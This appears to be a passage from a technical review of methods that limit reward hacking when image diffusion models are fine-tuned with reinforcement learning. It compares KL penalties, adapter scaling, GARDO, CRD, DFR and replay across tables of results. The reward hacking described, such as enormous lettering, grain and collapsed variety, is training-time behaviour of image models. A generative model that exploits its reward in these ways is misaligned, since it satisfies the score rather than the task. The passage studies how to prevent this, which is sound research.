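Cheng and colleagues compared blending with retraining. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward with rank-4 adapters and 25 prompts about coloured objects, then tested it on 1,000 similar prompts. The average reward at each blending weight closely followed that of models retrained with the corresponding KL penalty. This supports the theory in a small, narrow setting, but similar average rewards don't show that the models' outputs are similarly diverse.

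They also mixed two adapters, one trained on ImageReward and one on an aesthetic score called VILA, giving each a weight of one half.

| Method | ImageReward | VILA | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.22 | −0.14 | 5.46 |
| Averaged weights | −0.12 | −0.04 | 5.46 |
| Blended predictions | 0.27 | 0.21 | 11.11 |
| Random switching | 0.31 | 0.14 | 5.64 |
| Retrained on both rewards | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5.46 |

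At full strength, the separate adapters scored 0.41 on ImageReward and 0.47 on VILA. Averaging their weights kept only about 16% of each gain, while the quadratic formula predicts 75% for half an adapter. The two adapters may have interfered with each other, so a single scaled adapter could do better. If $A$ and $B$ were averaged separately, instead of their products, that would also have cut each adapter to a quarter of its strength. Still, the result is a reason to measure the reward at each scale instead of relying on the formula.

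Blending predictions kept far more of both gains but doubled the generation time. Random switching avoids most of the extra time by using only one adapter at each step, chosen at random according to the weights. The random choices average out over many small steps. Cheng and colleagues don't use random switching to control the KL penalty because one weight can become negative, but that happens only when $w$ is above 1. To turn an adapter down, one could switch it on at each step with probability $w$, which should approximate blending at about the normal speed.

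### Changing the strength during denoising

A single value of $s$ or $w$ weakens the adapter equally at every denoising step. Jena and colleagues argue that this is wasteful, because the early steps settle the composition, where variety comes from, and the later ones fill in detail. Their alternative, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), starts with the original model and gradually hands over to the tuned one:

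$$\hat{\epsilon} = \gamma(t)\,\epsilon_{\text{pre}} + (1-\gamma(t))\,\epsilon_\theta, \qquad \gamma(t) = 1 - \left(\frac{T-t}{T}\right)^p$$

The weight shifts from entirely on the original model at the start ($t = T$) to entirely on the tuned model at the end ($t = 0$). With $p = 2$, the setting for the paper's sample images, the original model still has 75% of the weight halfway through. A larger $p$ keeps the original model's weight high for longer. Like other forms of blending, AIG needs no retraining but takes two predictions per step.

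AIG had a better trade-off between reward and diversity than either scaling or the penalty for both models trained on PickScore, but the advantage was smaller for the models trained on HPSv2. In a user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes on sets of nine images per model. They preferred AIG to ordinary DRaFT for diversity and quality, with no loss in how well the images matched the prompt. The study didn't include a scaled adapter, so the evidence that AIG beats scaling comes only from the automatic measures.

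AIG relies on the assumption that every composition the original model might produce has a high-scoring version nearby. Jena and colleagues consider this reasonable for style but doubtful for the number and position of objects, and AIG did not noticeably improve prompt matching. If the original model lays out three dogs for a prompt that specifies two, the tuned model takes over too late to remove one easily.

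*MixGRPO* (2025) uses the opposite order, with the tuned model for the first 80% of the steps and the original model for the rest. The paper reports that this split reduced hacking while keeping the images well aligned with human preferences. Using the tuned model for only the first 20% of the steps raised ImageReward from 1.089 to 1.372, so much of the benefit of training came from the early steps. This order can limit grain, but it can't restore the variety in composition that the tuned model has already lost, which is the problem AIG addresses.

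## How these safeguards compare with a penalty against the frozen model

The frozen-model penalty worked less well than adapter scaling in DRaFT's experiment, but there the penalty compared the two models' predictions only at the last denoising step. Reinforcement learning methods usually apply it at many noise levels, and it has worked much better that way. The penalty is also the usual alternative to replay, so replay is worth the extra data only if it protects the images better or protects something the penalty doesn't.

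### What the penalty compares

For a flow model, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{frozen}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\;x_0\sim p_\theta,\;t,\;\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,c,t) - v_{\text{pre}}(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $x_0$ is an image that the trained model itself generated for prompt $c$, and $x_t$ is a partly noised version of it. Training multiplies this term by a strength $\beta$ and adds it to the reward loss. The scale of $\beta$ differs between methods, so a value of 3 in one paper can mean a weaker penalty than 0.04 in another.

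Flow-GRPO gets $x_t$ from the half-finished arrays the model produces while generating. Newer methods such as RAM let the model finish the image and then add fresh noise to it, which makes training much faster. With Flow-GRPO's arrays, the penalty is a reweighted form of the step-by-step KL described earlier. With the right weights, the sum over steps is an upper bound on the KL between the two models' finished images. Passaro and colleagues credit this result to the DPOK paper. They add that the connection is looser with freshly noised images, because the weights on the noise levels are heuristic.

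The penalty is more closely related to replay than it looks. Let $\bar v(x_t,c,t)$ be the average of $\epsilon - x_0$ over all the combinations of real image and noise that could have produced $x_t$. The replay loss then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta - (\epsilon - x_0)\rVert^2 \;=\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta - \bar v\rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

The cross term vanishes because $\epsilon - x_0$ averages to $\bar v$ at every $x_t$. Pretraining trains the model to predict $\bar v$, so a good pretrained model has $v_{\text{pre}} \approx \bar v$ on noised training images. Replaying the pretraining data is therefore nearly the same as applying the frozen-model penalty to noised real photographs. The main difference is that replay uses real images, while the frozen-model penalty uses images the model generates.

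Replay can miss grain that the model adds only to its own half-finished images, but the frozen-model penalty can catch it. If the model stops drawing diagrams, the penalty has none on which to compare the two models, but replay still includes any diagrams in the original data. These differences are a reason to use both safeguards, as long as the frozen model's predictions are sound on the images it receives, which Ye and colleagues doubt.

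The methods also differ in the data, computation and memory they require. The penalty needs only prompts, whereas replay needs captioned images. But the penalty also needs the frozen model's prediction for every noised image, which requires an extra forward pass and, in full fine-tuning, a second copy of the weights. For FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion parameters, that copy would take 24 GB at two bytes per parameter. Training through an adapter avoids the copy.

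### The first methods to use it

DPOK combined the penalty with an adapter in 2023. DPOK's experiments were small, with about 200 prompts at most, according to *PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024). DDPO, the reinforcement learning method from Black and colleagues, trained stably on about 400 prompts without the penalty.

Deng and colleagues wanted to train on far more prompts, and they built the penalty into the training target. The best model under a reverse-KL penalty is $p^*$, the pretrained distribution reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Taking logarithms for two images $x^a$ and $x^b$ with the same prompt and subtracting removes the unknown constant $Z(c)$:

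$$\log\frac{p^*(x^a\mid c)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x^a\mid c)} - \log\frac{p^*(x^b\mid c)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x^b\mid c)} = \frac{r(x^a,c)-r(x^b,c)}{\beta}$$

PRDP generates pairs of images and trains the model to minimize the squared difference between the left-hand and right-hand sides. In practice, it uses the probabilities of whole denoising paths, because no one can compute the probabilities of finished images. A larger $\beta$ shrinks the target on the right, so the model learns to stay closer to the pretrained one.

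On 45 prompts for paintings of animals, PRDP raised the HPSv2 score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.2855 to 0.3471, compared with 0.3398 for DDPO. With more than 100,000 prompts, PRDP trained stably and DDPO failed. These results show that a method with a built-in penalty can reach high rewards, but the penalty may not explain PRDP's advantage, because the two methods also have different losses. PRDP also needed a limit on the size of each update, without which its images soon turned into noise.

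PRDP is one of the few examples here of the penalty working without an adapter. It trained all the weights of the denoising network and used no replay.

### Does the penalty only delay hacking?

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* makes the most direct case against the penalty. It reports that runs with and without the penalty hack in qualitatively similar ways once they reach comparable rewards, but it gives no scores for the penalised runs. If this observation holds, the penalty only slows training, and stopping early would work just as well.

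In theory, the penalty should also keep an ideally trained model as close to the pretrained model as possible for the average reward it earns. If another model earned the same average reward as $p^*$ with a lower KL divergence from the pretrained model, it would do better on the penalised objective, which is impossible because $p^*$ is the best solution. But the closest model can still be a hacked one. If drawing enormous letters is a smaller change than learning to spell, the penalty favours the enormous letters.

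Published results also count against the strong version of the claim. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects Flow-GRPO's scores with and without the penalty. The last three columns are held-out scores on DrawBench prompts.

| Flow-GRPO training | Target reward | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
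| None (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium) | – | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Legible text, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Legible text, with penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 |

The penalised models reached almost the same target rewards with much better images, so the penalty must have done more than change the speed of training.

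The penalty kept individual images good, but the model still lost about half its variety. Passaro and colleagues measured a diversity of 0.155 for the released Flow-GRPO model for GenEval, compared with 0.302 for the original model. The released model's ImageReward on DrawBench is 1.01, so it is almost certainly the penalised version. Its loss of variety is expected because reverse KL penalises such losses only weakly.

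Raising the penalty against the frozen model doesn't reliably limit reward hacking. Passaro and colleagues trained RAM at several penalty strengths and compared the models once they reached the same reward on each task, which was 0.95 for GenEval and 0.96 for legible text. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Target reward | Penalty strength | Drift (FID) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Original model | – | 0.302 |
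| GenEval | 1 | 132.9 | 0.163 |
| GenEval | 2 | 117.0 | 0.170 |
| GenEval | 3 | 113.2 | 0.184 |
| Legible text | Original model | – | 0.258 |
| Legible text | 2 | 219.1 | 0.128 |
| Legible text | 4 | 138.0 | 0.185 |
| Legible text | 5 | 136.8 | 0.192 |

On GenEval, tripling the penalty restored only 15% of the lost diversity. Even that gain is uncertain, because it was only as large as the standard deviation of the runs at strength 1 (0.021). At strength 4, the reward in every run peaked and then declined, and not every run reached 0.95. Developers therefore can't recover the lost diversity just by raising the penalty further.

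The penalty had a much larger effect in the text experiment. Raising its strength from 2 to 5 cut drift by 38% and restored about half of the lost diversity. ImageReward on the text prompts rose from 0.55 to 1.04, slightly above the original model's 1.00. The weakly penalised models made far worse images even though all the models reached the same text score. This again contradicts the idea that the penalty only delays reward hacking.

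The results may differ, though the experiments don't test this, because GenEval rewards a correct arrangement of objects, and a model can satisfy it by drawing one plausible arrangement every time. The frozen model would also draw that arrangement fairly often, so the penalty for it is small. Enormous lettering on an empty background is rarer in the frozen model's output, so the penalty is larger.

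### Penalising only suspicious images

The penalty also slows training. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw the right number of objects. After 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.77 without a penalty, but only to 0.56 with a penalty of 0.01 and to 0.41 with one of 0.04. They argue that most of this penalty is unnecessary, because only images with undeserved scores need to be penalized.

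Their method, GARDO, looks for such images by comparing the target reward with two other scorers, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. For each scorer, it calculates the share of the batch that an image outscores. If an image outscores 95% of the batch on legible text but only 30% and 20% on the other two scores, GARDO subtracts the average of those two from the first to get a suspicion value of $0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70$. It penalizes only the most suspicious images, initially the top 10%, and adjusts that share when suspicion in the batch is unusually high or low.

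GARDO also replaces the frozen model with a copy of the current one whenever the KL term passes a threshold, or after 100 steps at most. This lets learning continue, but it weakens the anchor. If training reached the optimum between resets, each round would multiply the distribution by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again, so after $n$ rounds

$$p_n(x\mid c) \;\propto\; p_{\text{pre}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{n\,r(x,c)}{\beta}\right)$$

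This is the optimum for a penalty of strength $\beta/n$. A run of 2,000 steps has about 20 or more rounds, so a penalty of 0.04 could act like one of 0.002. Real training doesn't reach the optimum in 100 steps, but the penalty still can't stop slow drift over a long run. A developer who uses resets should keep measuring drift from the original model.

The last part of GARDO is a diversity bonus. It multiplies the advantage of each above-average image by that image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. Below-average images get no bonus, so training doesn't reward images for being strange but bad.

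These are the results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval:

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity bonus | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached the same GenEval score as the run with no penalty and kept much more of the original quality, though not all of it. The comparison with the ordinary penalty is less informative because that model had reached a score of only 0.81 and might have matched GARDO with more training.

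Some of GARDO's other results are also less independent of its training than they look. GARDO reports ImageReward and the aesthetic score as unseen metrics, but its method uses both to choose which images to penalise. It measures diversity with DINOv3, which its diversity bonus also uses, so the rise from 19.98 to 24.95 is partly a gain on a training target. PickScore, HPSv3 and the diversity score of the version without the bonus are more independent evidence.

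In a second experiment, He and colleagues trained DiffusionNFT on GenEval and gave the model with the ordinary penalty more time. After 1,200 steps, it reached a GenEval score of 0.90 and an HPSv3 score of 10.04. The model without a penalty reached 0.94 on GenEval after 400 steps, but its HPSv3 score was only 5.66. GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval in 400 steps, with an HPSv3 score of 12.17. But its diversity score was 14.57, a third below the original model's, even with the bonus.

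A simpler change is to stop dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In runs without a penalty, this raised HPSv3 from 6.73 to 6.91 on GenEval and from 8.11 to 8.32 on legible text, with almost no loss of target reward. The gain is small, but the change requires no extra computation.

### Scaling the penalty with the reward

Zhu and colleagues leave the penalty on for every image but make it stronger for images with high rewards. Their method, Centered Reward Distillation (CRD), extends PRDP's idea from pairs to groups. It trains the model so that each image's log-probability ratio, measured against the group average, matches its reward measured the same way. The ratio compares the current model with a slowly updated copy of itself, so the pretrained model no longer limits drift. A separate penalty does that:

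$$L_{\text{KL}} = \beta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x_0,c)\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,c,t) - v_{\text{pre}}^{\text{guided}}(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The reward here lies between 0 and 1, so an image that scores 0.9 gets nine times the penalty of one that scores 0.1. This lets the model change quickly where its images score badly, but gives it less freedom to raise scores that are already high. The drawback is that an image gets the same penalty whether it deserves its 0.9 or the reward is mistaken, whereas GARDO is designed to distinguish the two cases.

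CRD's penalty compares the new model with the pretrained model run with classifier-free guidance. CRD trains the new model to work without guidance, but the pretrained model is much weaker without it, so a penalty against the unguided version would pull the new model towards poor images. Each guided prediction takes two passes through the frozen network instead of one. Without any reward, CRD's penalty would train the new model to imitate the guided pretrained model, so some of the improvement in image quality may come from this imitation.

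On GenEval, CRD scored 0.93, with an ImageReward of 0.98 and an aesthetic score of 5.44. DiffusionNFT scored 0.92, with an ImageReward of 0.63 and an aesthetic score of 5.30. Because the two methods' GenEval scores are so close, CRD's higher scores on the other two measures are good evidence that CRD as a whole limits hacking. On legible text, CRD and Flow-GRPO with an ordinary penalty both scored 0.92, but Flow-GRPO had a higher ImageReward, 0.95 compared with 0.87. CRD's advantage on that task was faster training.

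The evidence for scaling the penalty with the reward is weaker. Zhu and colleagues compare reward curves and sample images from runs with and without this scaling, and conclude that it speeds up learning with little loss of quality. They report no measure of diversity in their main results. In another test, the images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds when the slowly updated copy followed the current model too quickly.

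### Rewarding a match with the pretrained distribution

GARDO and CRD still penalise predictions during denoising. Passaro and colleagues add a reward for keeping the finished images, taken as a set, similar to the pretrained model's. They call the method Distributional Functional Rewards (DFR). One version uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets through the distances between their members:

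$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\rho(x,y)\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\rho(x,x')\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\rho(y,y')\right], \qquad \rho(x,y) = \lVert x-y\rVert^{1.75}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent images from the trained model, and $y$ and $y'$ come from the pretrained model for the same prompt. The distances are between latents, so this version needs no extra vision network. The result is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

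Reinforcement learning needs a score for each image, whereas MMD is a single number for the whole set. The solution is to ask how MMD would change if the model drew image $x$ slightly more often. The middle term contains the trained model twice, so its derivative has a factor of two that cancels the half. Reversing the sign gives the reward:

$$r_{\text{MMD}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_\theta}\left[\rho(x,x')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{pre}}}\left[\rho(x,y)\right]$$

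DFR gives an image a higher reward if it is far from the trained model's other images and close to the pretrained model's. During training, it estimates the average distances using the 24 images in each group and eight saved images from the pretrained model. It then adds a multiple of this reward to each image's advantage and keeps the frozen-model penalty.

Suppose the pretrained model generates two images, A and B, equally often, and the distance between them is 1. If the trained model generates A 90% of the time, A scores $0.1 - 0.5 = -0.4$ and B scores $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$, which pushes the model back towards an even split.

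Now suppose the trained model also draws a hacked image with probability $h$, at distance 1 from both others, and divides the rest equally between A and B. The hacked image's reward is $-h$, and the reward for A or B is $h/2$. The gap is $1.5h$, which is 0.015 when 1% of the images are hacked and 1.17 when 78% are. So DFR discourages collapse onto an exploit but does little to prevent the exploit from first appearing. This is true in general, because when the two distributions match, the two averages in the formula are equal and every possible image gets zero reward. The frozen-model penalty is therefore needed to stop rare exploits from spreading.

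Two other versions replace MMD with the Fréchet distance or with DreamSim diversity, which only makes images differ more from one another. The table compares each version with the best setting of the ordinary penalty at a reward of 0.96 on both tasks.

| Method | GenEval: drift | GenEval: diversity | Text: drift | Text: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| Ordinary penalty (RAM) | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
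| With MMD | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| With Fréchet distance | 112.0 | 0.193 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| With DreamSim diversity | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

The DreamSim version restored 40% of the diversity still missing on GenEval and 48% on text. The evaluation uses a different DreamSim branch from the reward, so this isn't simply a gain on the training target, although the two branches measure similar things. The other two versions reduced drift more on text. ImageReward and PickScore scores stayed close to those under the ordinary penalty, so the extra diversity didn't noticeably lower the quality of individual images.

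DFR makes each training step take 3% to 9% longer. It can't correct a faulty reward, and it preserves the pretrained model's biases along with its variety. Passaro and colleagues report no human votes, so it isn't clear how much of the extra variety people would notice or want.

### Changing the reward instead

Adding rewards makes some exploits less effective. When *Explicit Critic Guidance* trained on GenEval alone, the model drew the right objects but simplified or dropped the background. Adding HPS brought back richer scenes. The paper says this delays hacking but doesn't prevent it, and also recommends early stopping.

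Training on several rewards at once slows progress on each. In the same paper, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.976 on GenEval after 300 iterations of training on that reward alone, but 0.924 after 300 iterations on GenEval, HPSv2.1 and CLIP together. In another test, He and colleagues gave an OCR reward 80% of the weight and split the rest between ImageReward and an aesthetic score. The OCR score rose much more slowly than with GARDO, which uses the same two scorers only to choose which images to penalise.

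Extra rewards may not improve diversity. The multi-reward DiffusionNFT model mentioned earlier had a diversity of 0.102, compared with 0.109 for a version trained only on GenEval. The multi-reward model also drifted more in DINOv2 features, at 1,468 compared with 1,352. The two models generated images with different guidance settings, which may account for some of the difference.

Sharpness-aware training, described earlier, changes the reward's gradient by smoothing the reward model. A one-dimensional example shows which exploits smoothing can remove. Suppose a false peak in the reward has the shape $\exp(-x^2/2w^2)$, and smoothing averages the reward over random shifts with standard deviation $s$. The height of the peak falls from 1 to

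$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+s^2}}$$

With $s=1$, smoothing leaves a narrow peak ($w=0.1$) with 10% of its height and a broad one ($w=10$) with 99.5%. It should therefore work best against fine grain and similar patterns that earn a high score only in an exact form. It should do little against very large lettering, which an OCR program can still read after almost any small change. Smoothing also requires a reward with a usable gradient.

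### Replay against a well-tuned penalty

The GARDO, CRD and DFR experiments all trained adapters on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. CRD and DFR used rank 32, and GARDO's paper gives 32 in one place and 64 in another. Their baselines had adapters of a similar size and still hacked the reward, so the improvements came from the penalties and bonuses. None of the three papers used replay in its method or tested DDRL as a baseline.

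The most direct comparisons of replay with the penalty are therefore still those covered earlier. Ye and colleagues found DDRL clearly better than a penalised Flow-GRPO, and Zheng and colleagues found mixed results on Z-Image. The newer experiments make the result from Ye and colleagues look less decisive. The table lists models trained from the same base model to render legible text, and gives the change in PickScore as a percentage of the original model's score. None of these models used PickScore in training.

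| Method | Text score | Change in PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| DDRL | 0.823 | 0.0% |
| Flow-GRPO, as run for the DDRL comparison | 0.845 | −1.2% |
| Flow-GRPO with penalty, original results | 0.92 | +0.4% |
| CRD | 0.92 | +0.3% |
| GARDO, after 600 steps | 0.92 | 0.0% |
| RAM, penalty strength 5 | 0.96 | +0.5% |
| DFR with Fréchet distance | 0.96 | +0.8% |

The papers used different evaluation prompts and settings, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. But several penalised models reached much higher text scores than DDRL without a drop in PickScore. A frozen-model penalty therefore doesn't always cause the damage seen in Flow-GRPO in the DDRL comparison. The penalty strength or learning rate in that run may have been poorly chosen. DDRL might also have reached a text score of 0.92 or 0.96 without such damage if it had trained for longer.

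A developer who already has captioned images that suit the model can add replay to a tuned penalty with little extra work, and replay covers kinds of image that the penalty is never computed on. Without such images, the penalty with a DFR-style bonus is an option with better evidence on variety than replay, because Ye and colleagues didn't measure diversity directly. In both cases, the developer still needs to check for exploits that the pretrained model could easily produce, since both safeguards are weakest against those.

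| Safeguard | What it constrains | What it needs | Best image evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Predictions on noised training images | Captioned images, real or generated | DDRL led Flow-GRPO by 22 points in blind votes at a similar text score |
| Low-rank adapter | The rank of each weight change, but not its size | No extra data or models | No experiment here isolates its effect on hacking |
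| Adapter scaling | The size of the final weight change | A trained adapter and scores at several scales | Beat early stopping and a last-step penalty on held-out PickScore |
| Frozen-model penalty | Predictions on the model's own images | The frozen model, or an adapter that switches off | ImageReward of 1.03 instead of 0.44 at a GenEval score of 0.95 |
| GARDO | Predictions on suspicious images | Two extra scorers and a vision network | HPSv3 of 9.27 instead of 6.73 at a GenEval score of 0.95 |
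| CRD | Predictions, most strongly on high-scoring images | A reward between 0 and 1, and two frozen passes | ImageReward of 0.98, against 0.63 for DiffusionNFT, at GenEval scores of 0.93 and 0.92 |
| DFR | The set of finished images for each prompt | Groups of images and, for MMD, saved reference images | Diversity of 0.225 instead of 0.174 at a GenEval score of 0.96 |
| Several rewards | Which images score well | More scorers, and new ones for held-out checks | Richer backgrounds in sample images when HPS joined GenEval |
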